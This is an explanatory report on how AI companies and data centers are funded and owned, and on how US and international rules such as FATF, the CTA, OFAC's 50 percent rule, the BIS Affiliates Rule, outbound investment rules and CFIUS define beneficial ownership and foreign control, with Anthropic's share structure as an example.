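# Beneficial ownership and hidden foreign control in AI companies and data centers

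## Why ownership of AI companies and data centers matters

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They train their models, and later run them for customers, in data centers, which are large buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips, the servers and cables that connect the chips, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The servers also store the models as files of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

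AI developers and data centers both need far more money than their founders have, so outsiders own a large part of them. Some of these investors are well known, others invest through funds and companies whose names reveal little about the people behind them, and a few are arms of foreign governments. Governments worry about who the owners are because an owner may be able to see information, make decisions or cut off services that matter to national security, and because the owner named on a share register or title deed may not be the person who ultimately benefits.

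### How an AI company raises money

A company raises money mostly by selling shares, or stock. A share is a slice of ownership that usually gives its holder a vote and a claim on any profits the company pays out. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. They also vote directly on a few matters, such as a takeover bid. Ordinary shares are called common stock (US Securities and Exchange Commission staff, 2024). Investors in young companies more often buy preferred stock, which entitles them to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold. It may also let them choose a particular director or approve major transactions. Some investors instead lend money through convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares.

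The right to a company's profits and the right to vote on its decisions can belong to different parties. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, on November 19, 2026. At that point Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, and none of those shares has a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, describes a single share, held by a company that the co-founders set up, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits.

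Before an IPO, a company sells its shares in private funding rounds. Each round sets a price for the whole company, called its valuation, which determines what percentage of the company new investors get for their money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in spring 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. At that valuation, $30 billion buys about 3.5 percent of OpenAI if the $852 billion includes the new money, and about 3.1 percent if it does not. Later rounds reduce existing investors' percentages because the company issues new shares.

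So $30 billion, more than most governments could spare, buys a stake of only a few percent. That limits the possible investors to the largest technology companies, the largest investment groups and states with money to invest. The sums keep growing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a round that valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion in its IPO, and $26 billion more from a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia at the same share price.

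Data centers cost even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 and spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These totals include other spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers account for most of the growth. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a London research firm expects such spending to take nearly all the cash the largest cloud companies generate from operations this year. If even these companies have little cash to spare, smaller builders have more reason to seek outside money.

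### Funds and the investors behind them

Much of that outside money comes through funds, which are legal entities that pool money from many investors and invest it for them. In the most common type, a limited partnership, a general partner runs the fund and picks its investments. The limited partners supply most of the money, have little or no say in what the fund buys, and can lose no more than they put in or promised to put in.

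When a fund buys shares in an AI company, the fund itself is their legal owner, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. The company's list of shareholders, its capitalization table or "cap table", shows the fund's name but not those of its limited partners. The law uses a separate term, beneficial owner, for the person who ultimately owns or controls an asset, though the exact test varies between laws.

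A limited partner in a fund that owns 2 percent of an AI developer normally has no vote at the developer and learns only what the general partner chooses to pass on, unless a side agreement gives it more. The fund's own involvement with the developer depends on the type of fund. SEC staff's *What do I need to know before starting a private fund?* describes what each type usually does. Venture capital funds buy minority stakes in young companies, advise them and sometimes sit on their boards. Private equity funds buy controlling stakes and take part in management. Hedge funds mostly trade and stay out of management.

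A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or fund set up for one purpose, here usually to hold a stake in a single AI company. In *The battle over SPVs in private markets*, which is partly a sales pitch, Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, explains that dozens of investors put money into the vehicle, but the company sees only one line on its cap table. SPVs can also stack. An investor may own part of a fund that owns part of another fund that holds the shares, and each layer adds another name between the AI company and the person whose money it is. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, cautions in *Know the Risks of Pre-IPO Funds and Potential Fraud* (2026) that buyers can end up "several layers removed from the actual stock".

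Investors who wanted shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX before they went public drove a rise in special purpose vehicles (SPVs) and multilayered schemes, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. In August 2026, the SEC brought fraud charges against two operators of such funds, who bought shares at one price and sold them to their own clients at a much higher one. The cases are evidence that this market can be murky, but not of hidden foreign owners. Many private companies reserve the right to approve any transfer of their shares, and a sale without approval may be void, which would leave the fund and its investors with nothing. But this right covers only transfers of the company's own shares. If an investor sells an interest in a fund two layers up, the name on the cap table stays the same and the company may never learn of the sale.

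Another kind of investor is the sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns, often built up from oil revenue or foreign currency savings. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. Such a fund may buy shares in its own name or invest as a limited partner in someone else's fund. It may want only a good return, but its owner is a government, which has aims that a pension fund does not.

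### Four ways an owner could matter

An investor with 3 percent of a company could affect security in four ways, which depend on different factors.

An owner could learn secret technical information, such as a model's weights, the methods used to produce them, or flaws in the company's defenses. Directors routinely receive confidential papers, and an investor without a director on the board may negotiate for briefings or access to staff. A company can limit this risk by giving investors financial accounts and sales figures but keeping them away from the research. Anthropic describes a commercial version of the risk in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public. It says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and might gain insight into its operations that helps their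 own products. Anthropic lists this as a possibility and does not report that it has happened. The risk also comes mainly from the cloud companies' role as suppliers, since Amazon and Google hold shares without votes.

An owner could sway a company's decisions, including ones that matter for security, such as which governments it will sell to, where it builds data centers and how much it spends on safeguards. A shareholder generally needs a majority of the votes or of the board to impose a decision, but it may be able to block one with just a clause in the investment contract that requires its consent. Influence can also be informal and leave little written record, as when a chief executive takes a large investor's call and considers its wishes.

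Control of computing power is a third route to harm. US export rules bar many Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so chips already installed in data centers elsewhere are valuable to them. Whoever controls such a data center could rent the machines to a barred user or ignore a customer who does so. This requires control over the hardware or the contracts for its use, but no stake in an AI developer. A related problem is lawful and much milder. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

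Finally, an owner could threaten to withdraw money or service. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from the Gulf, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he wanted any such stake to be "purely financial", with no leverage over the company. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* quotes him conceding that the unspoken promise of money in future rounds can still give investors "some soft power". The concession carries weight because he was arguing for the investment. Denying an investor votes, board seats and technical secrets does not remove this influence, because the company may still need the investor's money.

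Investors have more power over an AI company when few others are waiting to invest. In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After interest fell short, it cut its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In early November, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) had reported $11 billion of new money, and the round was still open on December 1. A company in that position is less able to turn away a new investor or risk annoying an existing one. Money already under contract is more secure. Amazon agreed in the spring to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI's going public or reaching a technological milestone, so Amazon cannot simply withdraw it.

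Losing a cloud supplier's service would hurt an AI company sooner than losing its investment. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Lichtenberg reports that 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces. A company has months to replace an investor who skips the next funding round, but it would have very little time to replace a supplier that cut off its computing, regardless of how many shares the supplier held.

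The size of a stake is a poor guide to the danger it poses. It gives some indication of an investor's voting power, if the shares carry votes, but much less of the investor's access to secrets and computing power or the company's need for cash.

### Open, private and concealed stakes

Talk of "hidden" foreign money often runs together three situations that differ in law and in the evidence it takes to establish them.

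In the simplest case, a foreign investor holds a stake openly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself named MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi, as a co-leader of its spring financing. Even when the owner is known, people may disagree about whether the stake is wise. To judge that, they need to know what rights came with it, which companies seldom announce.

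Stakes that are lawful but not public are far more common. US law lets private funds invest without public disclosure, and a companion guide by Goodwin (2025) lists ordinary reasons for doing so, including lower costs, fewer lawsuits from investors and keeping a strategy hidden from competitors. A company that sells shares privately will often file a short notice, Form D, with the SEC. The form gives basic facts such as the names of the company's executives, the size of the offering and the date of the first sale, according to the agency's glossary, but it does not name the investors.

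The size of even the most famous stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed for years. In June 2026 Nolan could give only outside estimates of Amazon's share of Anthropic, in the "mid-to-high teens", because Amazon did not disclose it. Google's share was known from court documents. Anthropic's prospectus then gave exact figures. Amazon holds 14.6 percent, which would rise to 23.6 percent if all its convertible notes became shares. Amazon and Google are two of the largest companies in the world and had no wish to hide that they had invested. A small foreign investor inside an SPV may not appear in the public record at all, and OpenAI will have no prospectus to consult until it goes public, which it now expects to do in the first half of 2027.

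The government may know about a stake that the public cannot see. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior federal officials chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses and some smaller foreign stakes for national security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal or recommend that the president block it. CFIUS keeps investors' filings confidential, so it may have reviewed a deal even if there is no public record of a review.

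Concealment from the authorities happens when an investor lies in a filing, omits a required filing, or puts a stake in the name of a nominee, someone who holds it on another's behalf, so that officials will not learn who is behind it. Failing to notify CFIUS is not by itself concealment. Notification is voluntary except in certain cases, such as a foreign government's purchase of a substantial interest in a business that deals in critical technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). An investor who lawfully chooses not to notify the committee has deceived no one, but takes the risk that it will review the deal at any later date. A reporter who finds a foreign name two layers up in an SPV has found a private stake. To call it concealed, the reporter would also have to show that someone had a duty to tell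 the authorities and did not.

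## Legal owners, beneficial owners and ultimate parents

An investor's duty to disclose a stake depends on how the relevant law defines an owner. The laws that apply to AI companies and data centers use different definitions, so the same shares can make an investor an owner under one law but not under another.

### The name on the register and the people behind it

The legal owner of a share is the person or company named on the company's share register, and the legal owner of a building is the one named on its title deed. These records matter in court, but they can reveal very little about who controls or benefits from the asset. Most shares that trade on US stock exchanges have the same legal owner, Cede & Co., a nominee for the central depository that handles trades between brokers. Cede & Co. does not seek to run the companies. Its name stays on the register so that brokers can trade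 shares without changing the register each time.

The legal owner may be at the bottom of a chain of companies, each owned by the one above it. The company at the top is the ultimate parent, and the person who owns or controls that company is the beneficial owner. Suppose a woman who lives in Beijing owns all of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns all of a company in Singapore, which owns a data center in Malaysia. The Singapore company is the data center's legal owner, the Cayman company is the ultimate parent, and the woman is the beneficial owner.

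Some companies have no beneficial owner in this sense. Microsoft is the ultimate parent of the companies it fully owns, but its own shares are so widely held that no single person has a large stake.

Some rules trace ownership only as far as the ultimate parent. A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for AI chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies that have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does. If the Singapore company in the example rented that much computing power, whether the chips needed a license would depend on where the Cayman company has its headquarters. As the law firm describes the test, the owner's nationality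 and address don't matter.

### Six definitions compared

The six sets of rules in the table differ in large part because they serve different purposes. Police tracing stolen money need the name of a human being, while an exporter needs to know whether it may sell to a customer.

| Law or standard | Who or what counts | Ownership line | Does control count without ownership? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
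| FATF standard | The natural person at the end of the chain | Each country chooses, commonly 25 percent | Yes | Authorities must be able to learn the person's name |
| US Corporate Transparency Act | An individual | 25 percent or more | Yes, if the control is "substantial" | The company reports the individual to the Treasury |
| US securities law | A person or company with power to vote or sell the shares | More than 5 percent of a class of voting shares | Only power over the shares themselves | The owner files a public report |
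| Sanctions 50 percent rule | A company that sanctioned persons own | 50 percent or more, adding all such owners together | No | Americans must freeze its property and may not deal with it |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | A foreign company that listed parties own | 50 percent or more, adding all such owners together | No, but it can be a warning sign | Exporters need a license to supply it |
| Proposed outbound investment rule | A company with ties to China or another country of concern | 50 percent or more, adding all such owners together | Yes | US investors may not invest, or must notify the Treasury |

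The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its standard, a beneficial owner is always a natural person (a human being), so a search that ends at a company is unfinished. Investigators look first for anyone with a controlling ownership stake. If they find nobody, they look for someone who controls the company in another way, such as through a contract or family ties. If that fails too, they record a senior manager. A record can therefore comply with the standard and still name an employee who owns nothing. Each country also writes its own law on beneficial ownership, because the FATF standard is not itself a law.

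The US definition comes from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company, directly or through others, or who has substantial control over it. A chief executive who owns no shares can therefore qualify. A nominee does not qualify, and the company has to report the person the nominee acts for. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

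A 25 percent ownership threshold is hard to reach in a very large company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought this autumn, a 25 percent stake would be worth more than $310 billion. Someone who held $100 billion of its shares would own 8 percent and not meet the ownership test.

US securities law sets a much lower threshold and defines a beneficial owner differently. Anyone who can vote shares or decide when to sell them is their beneficial owner, regardless of who receives the profit, and must report publicly on holding more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares. The owner can be a company, and one share can have several beneficial owners. In a typical fund, the general partner votes and sells the shares, so the general partner is the beneficial owner and the limited partners, whose money it is, are not. Shares without votes do not count toward the 5 percent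 unless their holder can convert them into voting shares within 60 days, so Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic does not by itself put Amazon over the threshold. New York also uses 5 percent in its disclosure rules for frontier developers.

### How ownership adds up along a chain

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Under its 50 percent rule, the same restrictions apply to any company at least 50 percent owned by people or companies on the list, even if OFAC has not named it. The rule also covers indirect ownership, but OFAC does not calculate this by multiplying the percentages at each level of ownership, as readers might expect.

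Suppose X is on the list. X owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. X's economic share of B, the part of B's profits that would reach X if both companies paid everything out, is half of a half:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, or 25 percent.

The rule still covers B, because OFAC never multiplies the percentages. An analyst works down the chain one company at a time. X owns 50 percent of A, so the analyst treats A as if it were on the list too and counts all of A's shares in B. Those shares make up 50 percent of B, so the rule covers B as well. Each further link of 50 percent halves X's economic share but doesn't change the result, so the rule also covers the fifth company in such a chain, where X's share is about 3 percent.

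Now suppose X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own 50 percent of a third company, C. X's economic share of C is

(0.25 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.25, or 25 percent again.

This time the rule does not cover C. X owns less than half of A and less than half of B, so none of their shares in C count. The rule counts either all of a company's holding or none of it. If X owned 49 percent of A and A owned all of another company, X would indirectly own 49 percent of that company and the rule would not cover it.

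The method produces odd pairs of results, but there is a reason for it. A holder's share of the money shrinks with each link in the chain, while its control may not. If X controls A, X can decide how A votes all its shares in B, including those bought with other investors' money. OFAC uses 50 percent ownership as a proxy for that control, though an imperfect one, because a holder of exactly half the votes can block decisions but cannot force them through.

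Adding together the stakes of several listed owners can bring a company under the rule. In the earlier structure where the rule did not cover C, if a second listed person, Y, buys 25 percent of A, then X and Y together own 50 percent of A. The analyst therefore counts all of A's 50 percent of C, and the rule covers C, even though X has bought nothing and the combined economic share of X and Y in C is only 37.5 percent. X and Y need not be partners or even know of each other. Direct and indirect stakes are also added together. If X owns half of A, A owns 40 percent of B and X owns another 10 percent of B directly, the total for B is 50 percent.

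So a company can fall under the rule because one of its distant shareholders sells shares to another. A bank that checks only its customer's largest owner may misjudge whether the rule applies.

### The Affiliates Rule

US export controls long had no such rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that exporters need a license to supply with many US goods and technologies. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that until September 2025 a listing covered only parts of the company that were not "legally distinct" from it, such as branch offices. A subsidiary is a separate company in law, so an exporter could often sell to it freely. A listed company could therefore try to get American equipment by buying through an existing subsidiary or setting up a new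 one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with a rule it released on September 29, 2025, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. BIS said it aimed to address "diversion concerns". Diversion means passing goods on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) compares the rule to OFAC's and reports that BIS named it the "Affiliates Rule" to distinguish the two.

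The rule adds restricted owners' stakes together, as sanctions rules do. According to Reed Smith, it counts stakes held by owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of OFAC's list. If a company on the Entity List owned 30 percent of a server maker in Malaysia and a company on the Military End-User List owned 20 percent, the rule would cover the server maker, although neither stake would be enough alone. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company they own. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), an unlisted company covered because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner of the next company down the ownership chain.

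Exporters often cannot find out exact ownership percentages, and BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for such cases. It applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer but does not know how much. The exporter must then establish the percentage or, if it cannot, obtain a license or find an exception that permits the sale. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the resulting duty to investigate "eye-popping". According to Thompson Coburn (2025), the most restrictive Entity List requirements apply when nobody can determine the percentages precisely. A customer that refuses to disclose its ownership may therefore lose the order.

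However, the warning sign works only if the exporter knows there is a listed owner. If a listed company holds its stake through a nominee, the exporter sees no warning sign. The exporter might still be fined if the ownership later came to light, because US export law allows civil fines without proof of knowledge, but the goods would already have been shipped.

The Affiliates Rule also depends on ownership, not control. It does not cover a customer that is 30 percent owned by a listed company, even if that company chooses most of the customer's directors. BIS advised exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared board members as a sign of possible diversion that calls for more care, but neither automatically creates a license requirement.

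The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025. It would return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless the agency acted. The official notice does not mention China, but a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2025) links to an English version whose headline places the suspension "After China Trade Talks". China postponed new controls on rare earth exports in the same truce.

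The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on November 5, four days before the deadline. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027 and gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the extension as relief for the truce. The timing supports that reading, and the two-month length suggests that the government has not decided what to do with the rule, but BIS has confirmed neither point. BIS also has not yet considered the public comments on the rule, but says it will do so in later rulemaking.

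For now, the "legally distinct" standard applies again, so a listed company's subsidiary is not subject to the listing restrictions unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too. Other restrictions may still block a sale. For example, the ultimate-parent test for AI chips in data centers does not depend on the Affiliates Rule.

### The outbound investment proposal

The Treasury has proposed a test that includes both ownership and control. It would apply to US investment in technology companies in China and a few other "countries of concern". Like an exporter, the investor has to work out who owns or controls a company that may be registered in another country.

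The US Treasury has run an outbound investment program since January 2, 2025. In about 21 months, it received roughly 100 notifications of investments in semiconductors and AI, according to the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal to replace the program's existing rules. The Treasury published the proposal on October 22, 2026 and is taking comments until December 7. Congress gave the program a statutory basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act requires final rules by March 13, 2027, and the existing rules apply until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

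The act's definition of a "covered foreign person", reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, has four branches, and a target that fits any one of them is covered:

- It is incorporated in a country of concern, organized under that country's laws, or has a principal place of business there.
- It is a member of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee or of the political leadership of a country of concern.
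- It is "subject to the direction or control" of a country of concern, its government, or anyone in the two groups above.
- Such parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the proposal's control test would depend on who can direct a company's management, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. The proposal would cover the company if that party is a Chinese citizen or resident, a Chinese company or a Chinese government body. For example, it would cover a company whose founder lives in Shenzhen and has sold 80 percent of the shares but kept the right to appoint the management. The founder's remaining 20 percent would not bring the company under the Affiliates Rule, even if the founder were on a list.

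The Treasury's new definition of a principal place of business would also include the location of a company's main activities, wherever its formal headquarters may be. Rhodium Group trace this change to Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of the US venture firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus. Rhodium Group infer that the new wording is probably meant to avoid the same difficulty, which is plausible.

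Another test depends on what a company owns rather than who owns it. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) describes it as covering a company anywhere in the world that holds stakes in covered Chinese companies and gets more than half of its revenue or net income from them, or incurs more than half of its capital spending or operating costs through them. A Singapore holding company with only Singaporean shareholders could be covered if most of its income came from a Chinese AI developer. The test may not be settled. The law firm Steptoe reads the act as having eliminated the financial test in the earlier rules, and Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) expected changes to the same definition. But according to Inside BCI, the Treasury has kept such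 a test in its proposal.

Investors must work out for themselves whether a company is covered, since the Treasury does not plan for now to publish a list, according to Inside BCI. The act prohibits an investor from buying shares in a company it "knows" is covered, but it defines knowledge to include having reason to know, so an investor cannot safely avoid asking.

The current outbound rules have their own method for calculating ownership through a chain of companies, used to determine which foreign companies a US investor is responsible for. Foley Hoag's *Understanding the U.S.’s New Outbound Investment Rules* explains that a "controlled foreign entity" is a foreign company with a US parent. A parent must hold more than 50 percent of the votes. If it does, all of its subsidiary's votes in the next company count as its own. If an investor holds 50 percent or less, the percentages are multiplied.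 An investor with exactly half the votes in company A, which has half the votes in company B, would therefore have 25 percent of B, whereas OFAC would count the full 50 percent.

### A fixed percentage or a test of control

Critics of a fixed ownership threshold object that anyone who knows the cutoff can stay just below it. A listed company that cuts its stake in a subsidiary from 51 to 49 percent may still run it as before, but the Affiliates Rule would no longer apply.

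The history of sanctions partly supports this. In 2018 the United States sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and En+, an energy company in which he held about 70 percent. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019, after his stake had fallen to just under 45 percent. But officials also limited his votes to 35 percent and required a majority of independent directors on the board. They could demand this because they had sanctioned En+ by name, so it needed their agreement to get off the list. A company restricted only through its owners, under the 50 percent rule, generally needs no such agreement. The restriction ends automatically once a genuine sale takes the listed owners below 50 percent.

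Aggregation blocks the simplest version of the maneuver, in which two listed companies split a subsidiary between them, because their stakes are added together. One of them has to find an unlisted buyer and either actually give up part of the business or trust the buyer to follow its instructions. In the second case, the buyer may be a nominee, which turns a lawful restructuring into concealment, but someone would have to prove that the buyer was acting as one.

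The case for a percentage is that banks and exporters can apply it. They deal with thousands of customers and must decide quickly, and they can buy ownership data and calculate the percentages. Control is harder for them to judge because it may depend on a shareholders' agreement that they have never seen and have no power to demand. CFIUS uses a test of control with no minimum percentage, but it can demand documents and take months over a single deal. If every exporter had to make the same judgment, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer, and the more cautious one would lose the sale.

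This reply is right about speed but overstates the certainty of percentages. Investors in private companies often have no duty to publish their stakes, and BIS acknowledged through Red Flag 29 that exporters will sometimes fail to find the figure. BIS estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule would spare it 245 license applications in a year. That is a small number for a rule that drew so many complaints, but it leaves out the hours exporters spend investigating customers who turn out to be unrestricted and the sales they abandon without applying.

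A test of control is easier to defend for outbound investment, because a venture fund makes few deals, negotiates each one for weeks and can refuse to invest until it has seen the target's contracts. Even so, the COINS Act lets investors ask the Treasury for an advisory opinion, so Congress evidently expected that some would be unable to apply the Act's "direction or control" test by themselves. Covington (2025) identifies the test and the advisory opinion procedure as the Act's most meaningful practical changes.

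Exporters have less time, so a fixed percentage is probably the better automatic rule for them, provided that officials also list by name the companies that a listed party controls with less than half of the shares. BIS already has the power to do that, but it has to find those companies first. Until it does, a listed party can control a company through a 49 percent stake without triggering the rule.

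## Control without a majority of shares

An investor can control a company with far less than half of its shares, or own nearly half and have no say in running it. For this reason CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in US businesses, looks at which decisions an investor has the power to make or block.

### How CFIUS defines control

The committee's regulations, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, define control as the power, direct or indirect and "whether or not exercised", to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company. This power may come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority" of them, seats on the board, a special share, a contract, an understanding among several investors to act together, or "other means". The law firm Pillsbury calls the committee's approach "functional" and says it "eschews bright lines".

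The regulation lists ten kinds of important matters, and others of similar weight count too:

- selling, leasing, mortgaging or pledging the company's principal assets
- reorganizing, merging or dissolving the company
- closing, moving or substantially changing its production, operating or research facilities
- major spending, new shares or debt, dividends, and the operating budget
- choosing new lines of business
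- entering into, ending or failing to honor significant contracts
- policies on the company's confidential technical, financial and other proprietary information
- hiring or dismissing senior managers
- hiring or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology or classified government information
- changing the company's charter on any of these matters

A foreign investor would have control of an AI developer if it could set the rules on who may see the developer's model weights, because those rules are a policy on proprietary information.

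A foreign investor can control a US company with a small stake. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign private equity fund gains control by buying 7 percent of a US company's voting shares along with the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, a foreign company gains control by buying 9 percent and getting vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. A foreign investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard protections does not have control, and neither does one with 20 percent that has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.

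Minority investors usually ask for some protection against the majority. CFIUS does not treat these six rights as control in themselves:

- to block a sale or pledge of substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
- to block contracts between the company and its majority investors
- to block the company from guaranteeing those investors' debts
- to buy enough of any new shares to keep the same percentage
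- to block changes to the rights of the investor's own class of stock
- to block charter amendments on any of these points

The first of these protections lets an investor block only the sale of the whole business, which keeps the company from disappearing. The list of important matters includes the sale of principal assets, and an investor who can block the sale of any major asset can interfere in how managers run the company. CFIUS judges any other protections case by case.

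Several investors can also control a company together. Suppose an American holds half the votes in a company and five unrelated foreign investors hold 10 percent each. If the five financed their purchases jointly and vote as a bloc, they control the company, even though they cannot outvote the American. Without such an arrangement, they do not control it. CFIUS also considers whether foreign investors are arms of the same government, which could matter when two funds of one foreign state invest in the same company.

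The same test applies inside a fund. In another of the regulation's examples, two limited partners each have 49 percent of a partnership and the general partner has 2 percent. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone controls the fund. If instead each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, all three have control. The percentages are the same in both cases, so an ownership chart would not distinguish them.

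### Covered investments

CFIUS could once review only deals that gave a foreign investor control, as the law firm CLM explains. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), added some smaller stakes, called covered investments. Under the definition in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, such a stake does not bring control but gives the foreign investor at least one of three things:

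- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a seat on the board, the right to observe its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, other than by voting shares

The definition covers only US businesses that deal in such technologies, infrastructure or data, and it exempts some investors from a few allied countries. An AI developer could qualify through its technology or through the personal data its users type in. The definition sets no minimum stake, so a foreign investor that buys 1 percent of a qualifying business and sends an observer to board meetings has made a covered investment, even if the observer cannot vote or speak.

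Investors and companies can often arrange a deal to avoid all three triggers. For critical technologies, technical information means what someone would need to design, develop, test or make the technology. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a fund that learns when a company has finished a prototype but receives no technical details, and so does not have access under the rule. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could tell a foreign investor that it had finished training a model without giving the investor access, but sharing the training methods could count as access if the model were a critical technology.

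A foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory board without making a covered investment. In the example in the eCFR, the board offers industry expertise but does not control the fund's investment decisions, and the limited partner gets no technical information, board rights or role in decisions at the company the fund has invested in. If the general partner began passing that company's research results to the limited partner, the investment could become covered even though no shares had changed hands.

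Some loans can convert into shares, so a lender may hold no shares at first but gain them later. The regulations call such a loan a "contingent equity interest", and CustomsMobile reproduces the definition. When CFIUS decides whether to count the future shares right away, it considers how soon the loan could convert and whether the investor can trigger the conversion. A foreign lender may therefore fall under CFIUS review before its loan converts.

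### Who decides at Anthropic

Founders of technology companies often keep control by holding a special class of shares. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has five classes of common stock, according to its prospectus.

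| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
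| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

If the founders agree, they win the general vote, which covers matters put to shareholders as a whole. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public mission, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

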